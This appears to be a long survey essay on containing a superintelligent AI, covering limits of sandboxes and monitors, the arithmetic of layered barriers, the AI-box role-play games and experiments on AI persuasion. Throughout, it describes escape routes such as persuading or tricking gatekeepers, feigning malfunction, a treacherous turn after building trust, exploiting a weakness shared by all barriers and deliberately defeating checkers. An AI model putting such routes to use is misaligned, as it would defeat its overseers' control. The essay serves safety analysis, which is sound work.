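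The software equivalent of the locked door is a sandbox or a monitor that stops a forbidden operation when a program attempts it. In the proof, harm is a single labelled routine, HarmHumans, which a monitor could block, but real harm seldom has a label. If an oracle gives chemists a molecule that damages the kidneys five years later, the program has only printed some text, and a monitor would have to predict the consequences of that text to identify it as harmful. The sandbox avoids the theorem only for harms that somebody can describe in advance as a computer operation.

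### Finite machines, random programs and adversaries

Real computers have finite memory, so in principle a checker can settle any question about them by running the program until it finishes or returns to an earlier state. This helps very little in practice, because even a memory of 300 bits, enough for fewer than forty letters of text, has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. Pérez-Acle proves that even with a time limit, a checker that is always right must spend about as long on some programs as it would take to run them. Franco and Gershenson show that for agents with limited memory and running time, the safety question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method for answering it.

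Random programs rarely hide a harmful act behind a long computation, so a checker would seldom run into these hard cases among them. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a toy computer, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, watching each program for only eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and watching for 128 steps missed none.

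Pérez-Acle then wrote programs designed to beat particular checkers. Like Contrary, each program gets its checker's verdict on itself and does the opposite. Of eight checkers, the one that ran the program for the whole time allowed was right every time, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. The paper concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". This is reassuring about software written by ordinary programmers, but much less so about a superintelligence trying to get past the checker, because it could write the hard cases deliberately.

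Successful tests are weak evidence for a similar reason. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, note that the statement "this sandbox has no exploitable flaw" covers infinitely many possible attacks, so no finite list of failed attacks establishes it, while a single successful attack refutes it. They apply this to the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents from a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. A better attacker, human or AI, finds more of the flaws that exist, but Kang and Kim prove that no automated search with a limit on its attempts can make "we found nothing" reliable in every case. A proof that the sandbox is safe would be much stronger evidence, though they add that even a proof moves the remaining risk elsewhere. For example, a proof about the sandbox's code wouldn't cover a channel that the engineers left out of their model, such as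 the processor's cooling fan.

### How often a barrier may fail

In the 2021 version of the containment paper, Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate methods might work, and that in the best case people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive" error rate. That rate might be acceptable, depending on how small it is and how many attempts the barrier faces. The following numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how any barrier performs against a superintelligence.

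If a barrier fails once in 1,000 attempts on average, and the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of surviving them, it can fail only about once in 100,000 attempts. For small risks, the failure rate required is roughly the total risk people will accept divided by the number of attempts. Accepting a 1% risk over a million attempts therefore requires a barrier that fails only about once in 100 million. An AI that thinks as fast as Vinge's prisoner might not take long to make a million attempts.

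To be 95% confident that a barrier fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, a team has to see it withstand about 300,000 attempts in a row, by a rule of thumb also used in drug trials. The tests would also need attackers as capable as the AI, and none are available.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A three-digit combination lock has 1,000 possible codes, so a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening it. A thief who guesses at random and forgets each failure has a 63% chance of opening it within 1,000 tries. If he remembers which codes failed and doesn't repeat them, he is certain to open it by then. If each dial also clicks when its digit is right, he can try 000, then 111, then 222, and so on, and open the lock by the tenth attempt. His first try has the same chance of success in all three cases, but he learns nothing from a failure in the first case, a little in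 the second, and much more in the third.

An AI facing a gatekeeper is probably most like the thief with the clicking lock. A gatekeeper who refuses a bribe instantly but takes a minute to refuse a plea to help a sick child has shown the AI what to try next. Each refusal changes the odds of the next attempt, so the 37% figure may be far too high.

It could also be too low. Suppose one gatekeeper in 1,000 gives in to the first request, while the other 999 never give in. The average failure rate on first attempts is still one in 1,000, but a gatekeeper picked at random has a 99.9% chance of surviving 1,000 attempts, because the only risk is picking the one who gives in. An average failure rate therefore isn't enough to predict how long a barrier will last. The prediction also depends on whether failures come from bad luck, a few weak gatekeepers or an attacker who is learning.

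Keepers can reduce the risk by limiting the number of attempts. A four-digit bank PIN would be useless against 10,000 guesses, but if the machine keeps the card after three wrong ones, a thief who guesses at random has only three chances in 10,000. A laboratory could similarly end an AI's access to people after a few suspicious messages, though it would then sometimes lose the system's help because of a false alarm.

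### One keeper, several keepers and several layers

A lone gatekeeper is a single point of failure. Adding gatekeepers can lower or raise the risk, depending on how many must fail for the AI to get out. Suppose each gatekeeper has a 1% chance of failing over the whole period, a figure chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from experiments.

If any one of 20 people can release the AI, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Having 20 such gatekeepers is therefore riskier than having one, even if a company might feel safer with 20, because each is a single point of failure.

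An AI facing successive barriers has to get past all of them. Three barriers that each fail 1% of the time fail together once in a million, if their failures are independent. But if a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, the probability that all three fail is about 0.1 × 0.01, or one in 1,000. This is about a thousand times the risk in the independent case, and the other nine tenths of the failures barely add to it. Engineers call this common-cause failure. For example, if a sandbox, a network filter and an activity monitor all run on the same operating system, one flaw in that system may defeat all three.

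The table gives the chance of release for four arrangements. The third is the split release code.

| Arrangement | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of 20 people can release the AI | about 18% | about 17% |
| Three of five people must agree | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Three successive barriers | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

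Shared causes hardly affect the group of 20, and even reduce the risk slightly, because when several people fail together, the AI needs only one of them. In the layered arrangements, shared causes determine almost all of the risk. Adding a fourth barrier with the same shared weakness would leave the risk at about one in 1,000, whereas cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a hundredth would reduce it to about one in 10,000. Spending money on making the barriers different from each other therefore reduces the risk more than spending it on another copy.

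The one-tenth figure is a guess, and it suits accidents better than attacks because a capable adversary deliberately looks for a weakness that all the barriers share. The shared portion could therefore be much larger against a superintelligence than in any record of ordinary breakdowns.

Adding operators lowers the risk if any one of them can stop a running AI, because all of them have to fail before the harm goes ahead. If 20 operators each have an independent 1% chance of failing, the probability that all of them fail is one in 10⁴⁰. That figure is not credible, because long before the risk gets so small, the main danger becomes a shared cause of failure, such as a display that shows all 20 operators the same false reading.

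### Containment among the other conditions for catastrophe

Engineers who study nuclear power plants use fault trees, diagrams that start from an accident and branch down into the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, draw one for an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Under an AND gate near the top are six conditions:

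- superintelligence by this route is possible;
- somebody builds an AI that can start the process;
- containment fails;
- human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail;
- the AI does not make its own goals safe;
- nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

If any one of these conditions is false, the catastrophe in the model doesn't happen. If, again for illustration, they were independent and each had a 50% chance of being true, the chance of catastrophe would be one in 64, or about 1.6%. Reducing the chance that containment fails would reduce this risk in proportion. The "last firewall" hope concerns the case where the other five conditions are already true, so the whole risk equals the chance that containment fails.

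The six conditions may also share causes. A company rushing to beat its rivals is more likely to skimp on both containment and safe goals, so multiplying the separate probabilities would underestimate the chance that all six conditions hold. Barrett and Baum don't assign any probabilities because they consider many of the quantities too uncertain.

They define containment broadly, as any measure that keeps a superintelligence from gaining enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Besides a box, this includes limits on its self-improvement and other AIs that police it. In the tree, containment fails if the AI's makers never use any or if the AI escapes. One way to escape is to persuade or trick a gatekeeper. Another is to pretend to malfunction, so that people switch off the containment to make repairs. A perfect gatekeeper would therefore block only one of several means of escape, and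 would not help with a project that has no gatekeeper.

Barrett and Baum describe containment failure in their tree in two different ways, which give very different probabilities. They first write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they restate this as the AI becoming superintelligent *and* nobody containing it. The first version makes each safeguard a single point of failure, so if each failed 10% of the time, independently, the chance of failure would be 19%. The second treats the safeguards as two layers that must both fail, which lowers the chance to 1%. The second version fits their definition better, since an AI that has become superintelligent but is still contained hasn't gained any advantage over humanity.

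### More boxes, more chances of escape

Since people may be unable to judge a superintelligence, some researchers would rather have other superintelligences do it. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes keeping several very different superintelligences in separate boxes, unable to talk to humans or directly to each other. Each can submit a proof that its goals are good, which the others judge. They gain or lose reputation depending on whether they side with the largest group that consistently agrees. A system is released if it has earned a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems accept its proof.

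The reasoning resembles a trick a professor might play on students who say a flat tyre made them miss an exam. The professor puts them in separate rooms and asks each one which tyre it was. Students who are telling the truth will agree, and liars who didn't prepare for the question probably won't.

Negozio admits that keeping many superintelligences in boxes raises the risk that at least one escapes, compared with trying to align a single system. If each of 20 boxes had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one escape would be about 18%, the same as for the 20 gatekeepers. The paper offers no design for the boxes and treats them as a problem to be solved first. The protocol therefore relies more on containment than a single box would, in exchange for a better judgement about which AI to release.

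Whether the judgement is better depends on another assumption of independence. In the mathematical appendix, honest systems make occasional random errors, while any pair that includes a dishonest system agrees only half the time, by chance. Two honest systems that each err 5% of the time would then agree on 90.5% of questions, and the honest group would stand out clearly after enough questions. But two liars will also agree if both think that the front right tyre is the obvious answer. Superintelligences trained on the same human writing might prefer the same false answer, which would be a common-cause failure among the judges.

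A treacherous turn would break the assumption more simply. A dishonest system could agree with the honest ones to build the reputation it needs to get out, then give a false answer when that one answer would free it or an ally.

A safety proof for each system would not cover the whole collection either. Franco and Gershenson show that agents that are safe on their own can behave unsafely as a group. For example, one agent might only write programs, while another only runs whatever programs it receives. Each is harmless alone, but the two can be unsafe once somebody connects them.

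## Role-play: the AI-box games

The AI-box game, which Yudkowsky started in 2002, is the closest substitute for real figures on how often gatekeepers fail. Two players, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper, talk by text for at least two hours, and the AI player wins if the gatekeeper decides to release the AI.

Yudkowsky was responding to people who wanted to keep an AI sealed off until it had convinced them it was safe. When he objected that human minds are not secure, they answered that they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would change their minds. In a July 2002 mailing-list message, he wrote that the experiment was meant to show they were wrong.

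### The rules

Yudkowsky put a suggested set of rules on his website the same year. The main ones are:

- The AI player can't offer the other person anything real, such as money after the game, or threaten them in real life. Within the story, the AI can promise anything, and it can lie.
- The gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking someone into typing the words of release doesn't count.
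- The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up, but can resist in any way, including by ignoring logic or dropping out of character.
- The gatekeeper has sole power over the decision and can't consult real friends or hand the AI over to a committee.
- The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say "here it is", and the game assumes that the cure is real.
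- If the players disagree about the rules, the gatekeeper has the final say.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both agree to.

A gatekeeper can win under these rules by typing "no" for two hours. Yudkowsky did not intend the game to be fair. He told the mailing list that both sides should have a reasonable chance of winning in ordinary role-play, but if the AI player had turned out to have no chance in this game, that would have answered the question.

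He wrote the rules only after playing twice. In those two games, the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum. He says he followed the AI player's restrictions anyway and wishes he had thought of the gatekeeper's rules earlier.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and against David McFadzean in July. He promised to pay Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept him in the box, but both released him. Yudkowsky announced the two games to the mailing list in *AI-Box Experiments* (2002) and invited others to use his rules.

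McFadzean already knew about Russell's defeat. According to *Shut up and do the impossible!*, an essay Yudkowsky had published by December 2008, McFadzean said that the defeat didn't prove anything and that he was still convinced nothing could make him open the box. Hearing that another confident person had lost apparently didn't protect him.

The essay also describes three later games. People began offering Yudkowsky thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose the money. He won one game, lost the next two and then stopped, because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose. According to other participants' records, the gatekeepers were Carl Shulman, who released him, and Russell Wallace and D. Alex, who didn't.

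His overall record is therefore three wins and two losses. His web page lists only the first two games because he never got around to adding the others, so a reader who relies on it will think he never lost.

### Games by other players

A forum user called Tuxedage has published the most detailed accounts of the games by anyone other than Yudkowsky. He lost his first game as the AI in January 2013. Yudkowsky's rules let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it, or look at other websites during the game. Tuxedage later banned both, which took away the gatekeeper's easiest defence.

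In September 2013, Tuxedage reported two victories in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. He won one as the AI, against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic, and the other as the gatekeeper, by keeping a player called Fjoelsvider in the box.

Later that month, Tuxedage reported two losses as the AI. His opponents paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 if they had released him. One of them, Alexei, worried that the AI player could win by inventing convenient facts, so they agreed that the gatekeeper would decide what was true in the story. Before the game, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning, and Tuxedage gave himself 90%. The other gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, gave Tuxedage less than a 1% chance and held out for five hours. Tuxedage had put his own chances in that game at 85%.

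Both gatekeepers were less confident after their games. They said they had come close to releasing Tuxedage, and guessed that he would beat an average person 80% or 90% of the time. But Tuxedage had been at least 85% sure of winning both games and lost both, so the AI player's confidence was a poor guide too. He later beat another anonymous gatekeeper and gave his record as three wins and three losses, including his win as gatekeeper. As the AI, he won two games and lost three.

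Another gatekeeper, a software engineer called Datawitch, describes losing to a housemate called Ra in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*. Losing to someone of roughly equal ability had seemed unimaginable to Datawitch. The two played from separate rooms with no money at stake, and Datawitch gave in after about four hours.

One AI player's loss shows how narrowly the rules define escape. After 2 hours and 20 minutes, the gatekeeper had not released the AI. Within the story, however, the AI had gained access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and nanobots of its own design were loose in the atmosphere. In a real laboratory, this would hardly be successful containment, but the rules count it as a win for the gatekeeper because even accepting a device that a real AI could obviously use to get free isn't the same as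 releasing it.

The table lists these games.

| AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | AI player |
| Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | AI player |
| Yudkowsky | Carl Shulman | Thousands of dollars | AI player |
| Yudkowsky | Russell Wallace | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
| Yudkowsky | D. Alex | Thousands of dollars | Gatekeeper |
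| Tuxedage | Unnamed | Unknown | Gatekeeper |
| Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Unknown | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Unknown | AI player |
| Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if released | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if released | Gatekeeper |
| Tuxedage | Anonymous | Unknown | AI player |
| Ra | Datawitch | None | AI player |
| Unnamed | Anonymous | Unknown | Gatekeeper |

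The AI player won six of these 13 games, or 46%. An essay called *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* similarly says that the AI "seems to win about half the time". But neither figure is a success rate, because the list contains only games that somebody chose to write about.

Gatekeeper wins may be underreported, because a player who simply refuses for two hours has little to describe. Several commenters on Datawitch's post said they had won as gatekeepers, and one wondered whether others had also kept quiet about predictable wins. Adding twenty unreported gatekeeper wins would reduce the AI players' share of wins to six in 33, or 18%.

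Counting missing games could also raise the figure. Babcock and colleagues cite a report on AI boxing that J. Corwin posted in July 2002. A reader of Tuxedage's post may have been recalling this report when they described one person playing the AI against a series of gatekeepers, all but one of whom released it. The reader called their own memory "extremely fallible".

The games also involve very few AI players, who chose their opponents. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage played the AI in ten of the 13 games and account for five of the six wins. After his first two games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, though he made exceptions for the later bets. Tuxedage accepted the highest bidders. Even a complete record of their games wouldn't predict how an average person would do, let alone a trained gatekeeper. To estimate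 that, researchers would have to recruit gatekeepers systematically and report every result, as they try to do in randomised persuasion trials such as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

### The unpublished transcripts

The most common complaint about the games is that nobody can read the transcripts. Yudkowsky told the mailing list in 2002 that if he published them, people would say they wouldn't have been convinced. His reason has some merit, because an AI player adapts to the gatekeeper, and someone who could resist what worked on Russell might still give in to something else.

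But secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether the games were genuine. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread started by Byzantine Laser on the forum of the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, a self-described scientist asked why anyone should believe the games had happened. Another user, who knew some of the players, replied that they were sincere but agreed that somebody should do the experiment properly and publish it.

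A gatekeeper might also have played the game but only pretended to be persuaded. Someone who already worries about AI might want the public to hear that the AI got out. A commenter on Datawitch's post raised this possibility, and it can't be ruled out for any particular game.

The idea that Yudkowsky arranged his wins with friendly gatekeepers doesn't fit his record very well, because he would then have had little reason to play two more games for thousands of dollars and lose. A third person also read the log of the SoundLogic game and confirmed that the players had followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for Tuxedage's five-hour loss. These checks make it unlikely that those two games were invented, but a reader can't tell from a log how hard a gatekeeper was trying.

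But publishing everything could change how people play. Datawitch said many things during the game that they wouldn't want online, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without an expectation of privacy. A gatekeeper who expects an audience also has a new reason to hold out, which is to avoid a reputation for being easy to fool. As a compromise, a reader suggested having a trusted outsider read the log and answer a few questions, such as whether the AI player had offered a real bribe.

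Hal Finney had proposed another check in a 2002 post to the mailing list. Before the game, members of the public would question the gatekeeper and suggest reasons for keeping the AI in the box. Anyone could read that conversation afterwards. If the gatekeeper still released the AI, outsiders would at least know how firm the gatekeeper's commitment had been before the game.

Secrecy may also keep future gatekeepers from learning how to defend themselves. The anonymous gatekeeper who held out for five hours said there would have been a large chance of defeat if Tuxedage hadn't written so much about his earlier games. Tuxedage agreed that he lost because of those posts. A laboratory training real gatekeepers would presumably want them to study every known failure.

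### Low stakes

A gatekeeper in the game knows that there is no AI. Russell could release Yudkowsky and lose $10 without endangering anyone. A real gatekeeper would have to believe that releasing the AI might be catastrophic, which is a much stronger reason to refuse than losing $10.

Yudkowsky's results fit this objection. He won both games with tiny stakes but only one of three with thousands of dollars at risk. Shulman, the only high-stakes gatekeeper who released him, later said he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. Shulman doubts that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a serious real-world reason to win.

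Five games are too few to show whether the stakes mattered. If they made no difference and the AI player won three of the five games, there would still be a 30% chance that those three included both low-stakes games. The gatekeepers also differed in other ways. Russell and McFadzean sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them, while Yudkowsky thought that the people who offered large sums were mostly curious.

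Some gatekeepers have offered to bet their own money on the point. One, who had read Datawitch's account, offered at least $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. It makes sense for an AI player to accept if they think their chance of winning is better than one in 11 (about 9%) and they can afford the loss. A series of such games with an independent referee would provide more evidence about motivated gatekeepers than the existing reports do.

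Higher stakes might also help a real AI. It could offer the gatekeeper things that a human player can only pretend to have, such as a treatment for a dying relative. A gatekeeper who believed the AI was benign would also have a strong moral reason to let it out. The game leaves out the fear of releasing a dangerous AI and the temptation to release a useful one, and nobody knows which would matter more.

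### Colleagues, delays and hidden gatekeepers

The rules also deny the gatekeeper some ordinary protections that a real employee could use. The gatekeeper can't leave before the time is up or talk to anyone else. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed.

SoundLogic's experience suggests that a real week might have helped. When readers asked whether SoundLogic still endorsed releasing the AI, SoundLogic said no after a fair bit of thought, and described the decision as something like a phase that Tuxedage had induced. If a laboratory required a delay between a gatekeeper's decision and the release, a phase like that could pass before it did any harm. Without a delay, a phase lasting only a few seconds would be enough to release the AI.

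Yudkowsky imposed these restrictions to test the claim that one determined person could simply refuse. His page lists several other arrangements for people to try. In one, the AI player has to persuade a whole committee, or a majority of it. In another, each member can physically open the box but is allowed to do so only if everyone agrees. The AI can talk to any of them in secret, and they can report the conversation to the others, truthfully or not. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the paper on oracles, suggested on the mailing list that the committee could sit together in one room while the AI talked to them through a computer.

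Members of the Eclipse Phase forum compared these ideas with prisons. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way. Byzantine Laser pointed out that a guard who wanted to help a prisoner escape would still have to get him past others, such as the guard at the front door, who have less interest in him. A laboratory could copy this by giving control of the computers and their outside connections to people with little or no contact with the AI. Another member noted that prison psychologists talk with inmates but don't carry the keys.

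Some players have gone further and proposed hiding who or what really controls the release. One idea is to give the gatekeepers a big red button that secretly does nothing. If a gatekeeper pressed it, the laboratory would learn that the AI could persuade people, while the AI stayed in its box. This works only if neither the gatekeepers nor the AI suspect the trick, and a capable AI might well consider the possibility.

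The comparison with prisons is encouraging but limited, because prisoners aren't far more intelligent than all their guards. As the arithmetic for several gatekeepers showed, a committee helps only if more than one member has to agree to release the AI and the members don't share a weakness. Taking away a gatekeeper's power to release the AI doesn't solve the usefulness dilemma.

### Why one success matters

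The usual reply to all these objections is that the AI player only has to win once. Datawitch argues that one win is enough to make the point because the AI player has severe handicaps. A human player isn't superintelligent and can't win by copying themselves to another computer. They also have only a few hours with the gatekeeper, while a real AI might have months of the gatekeeper's working days.

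If Russell sincerely tried to win, his defeat refutes his belief that nobody could persuade him. It doesn't strictly prove anything about other people, but they usually think they are different because they can't imagine an argument that would work on them. Russell, McFadzean and Datawitch couldn't imagine one either, and they still lost. Alexei won, but he too now calls trying to imagine such an argument a terrible way to estimate how easily someone could persuade you.

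This suggests that a gatekeeper can be persuaded to give in, and the argument extends fairly easily to a superintelligence. If a human could type messages that made a particular gatekeeper give in, a superintelligence that knew as much about the gatekeeper could type them too. That condition matters because Ra lived with Datawitch, while an isolated AI would have as few facts as Vinge's prisoner.

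The gatekeepers' wins don't extend to a superintelligent AI in the same way. Someone who resisted Tuxedage for five hours did so once, in a game he played badly, which is little evidence that they could resist a far more capable opponent.

The AI players' wins also don't show how often a real gatekeeper would fail, or that containment is useless. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Shulman, who released him, still supports containment, which he considers cheap and potentially helpful. He expects it to work better for systems that are only modestly superintelligent.

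## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

The AI-box games involved a handful of players, most of whom had volunteered for the challenge, and a human always played the AI. Randomised experiments avoid these problems by assigning hundreds or thousands of people to talk with a real AI system or a human, then comparing the groups. But most of these experiments measure whether people change an opinion or an answer, and a gatekeeper could change either and still refuse to open the box.

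### AI systems against expert persuaders

The largest of these studies is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues first published in June 2026. It contains four randomised experiments, with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The experiments were single-blind, meaning participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

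In three of the experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how many points closer to the persuader's side their participants ended up than the control group did.

The researchers began with 132 ordinary online workers as persuaders. To find better ones, they ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired professional canvassers with a median of about 10,000 career conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against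 the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The AI systems, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, beat every group. The table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for the coached debaters come from a separate analysis, so they aren't exactly comparable with the other rows.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
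|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Best tournament players | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The debaters improved by only 1.0 point after coaching, which could be chance (−0.5 to 2.5). In the first two experiments, the best human persuader's estimated effect was four points below the AI average.

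The fourth experiment measured an action, donating to charity. Participants received a £1 bonus and, after talking with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, could give any part of it to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group (16.6 to 26.0), more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6).

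Part of the AI's lead came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with a canvasser (2.6 to 9.5). A gatekeeper makes a yes-or-no decision, so this smaller difference is probably the better guide to how much an AI's skill would matter.

### Why the AI did better

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the amount of information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held an AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation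 in persuasive effect.

This is good evidence that volume matters, but it doesn't explain why. Each extra claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

The total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). A gatekeeper with no independent way to check an AI's claims would probably also have trouble spotting falsehoods.

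A laboratory could easily adopt the experiment's limit on length and speed, which reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%. But even with the limit, the AI was as persuasive as coached debating champions. The researchers had also instructed their AI systems to persuade by giving information, and a superintelligence might find a more persuasive way to use 50 words.

### Planning around what the listener knows

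Chalmers's argument against leakproof boxes assumes that an AI could work out what would move its observers. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025, persuades people this way. Theory of mind is the ability to understand people's actions in terms of their beliefs and desires.

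In their game, the persuader wants a listener to choose proposal A over B and C. The listener knows only some of the facts and starts out preferring C. Learning two particular facts would make A the listener's best choice, but learning all the facts would make B the best. The persuader therefore loses by revealing either nothing or everything. To win reliably, the persuader has to find out what the listener knows and cares about, and then choose which facts to reveal.

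The listener in the first experiment was a simple program with fixed preferences. It answered questions honestly but volunteered nothing, and only relevant facts could change its choice. In the other two, the listeners were people, who followed either preferences assigned by the researchers or their own. Some persuaders could see what the listener knew and wanted, while others had to find this out. The table shows how often each persuader succeeded.

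| Listener | o3, had to find out | People, had to find out | o3, could see | People, could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned preferences | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own preferences | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When it had to find out the program's preferences, o3 did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random, and human persuaders did much better. With human listeners, o3 did at least as well as the human persuaders, although it asked less than one question per game on average. It mostly supplied facts, which fits Hackenburg's explanation. Human listeners also made the task easier by mentioning what they cared about without being asked. Some of the percentages are based on few games, including the 94%, which comes from only 18.

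Being persuaded in this game could benefit a player. Moore and colleagues found that people with assigned preferences almost never made a worse choice than the program would have made from the same information. In 19% of games, the people made a better one, because proposal A sometimes suited both players. A gatekeeper and a dangerous AI have no such common interest, so o3's success with people may exaggerate how often it would get past a gatekeeper.

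The program's resistance suggests that a gatekeeper could decide in advance what would justify a release, ignore everything else and volunteer nothing about themselves. But the program accepted every fact it received as true, so a gatekeeper who copied it completely would release the AI if told a well-chosen lie. o3's failure to ask the right questions is also a weakness of one model from 2025. Its success rate rose from 6% to 65% once it could see the program's information and goals, and a superintelligence would presumably be much better at finding these out.

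### People with a reason to resist

There appears to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers told people to refuse an AI no matter what it said, or paid them for refusing. In the closest studies, participants had a reason to be careful.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid participants for correct answers in a ten-question quiz and warned them that their chat partner, who might be a human or an AI, might not be helpful. On about half the questions, the partner argued for the wrong answer. Participants then chose that answer 45.7% of the time when the partner was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 35.4% of the time when it was a human who earned a bonus for persuading them.

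People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the answers wrong. Claude therefore misled participants on roughly 15% of the questions, and on most of the others they either resisted or would have been wrong anyway. Participants also became more resistant with practice. Compliance with Claude started about 13 points higher than compliance with the human persuaders and fell by about one point with each further question. After a participant stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. Compliance with human persuaders barely fell in the same situation.

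This suggests that a gatekeeper who catches an AI in one bad argument will trust it less afterwards. A capable AI could therefore avoid making any argument that the gatekeeper can check and reject.

An AI could also build trust before trying to persuade someone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students discuss five reasoning questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. They warned the students in the instructions that the AI might be wrong and told them to think critically. In the first experiment, the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, the AI always argued against the student's original answer.

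If the AI had been right four times, it persuaded the student on the fifth question 95% of the time. Its success rate was just as high when the answer it argued for was false (96%, though from only 24 conversations). Such a record would be useful to an AI planning a treacherous turn. If the AI had been wrong four times, it still succeeded 61% of the time. The students were very unsure about the fifth question, however, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance.

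When the researchers withheld the correct answers, the students could no longer tell good advisers from bad ones. An AI that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. A gatekeeper usually gets no such feedback either. Nobody can tell them whether a refusal was correct, and they would learn that releasing the AI was a mistake only after they had done it.

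More encouragingly, the surer the students were of their original answers, the less often the AI changed their minds. A gatekeeper who has firmly decided to refuse beforehand should therefore be harder to persuade than most of these students.

### A second AI as adviser

A gatekeeper who can't judge an AI's arguments unaided might get help from another AI. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a "warden", a second AI that reads the conversation and privately warns the person. The warden cannot see the first AI's private reasoning or block its messages, and the person can ignore the warnings.

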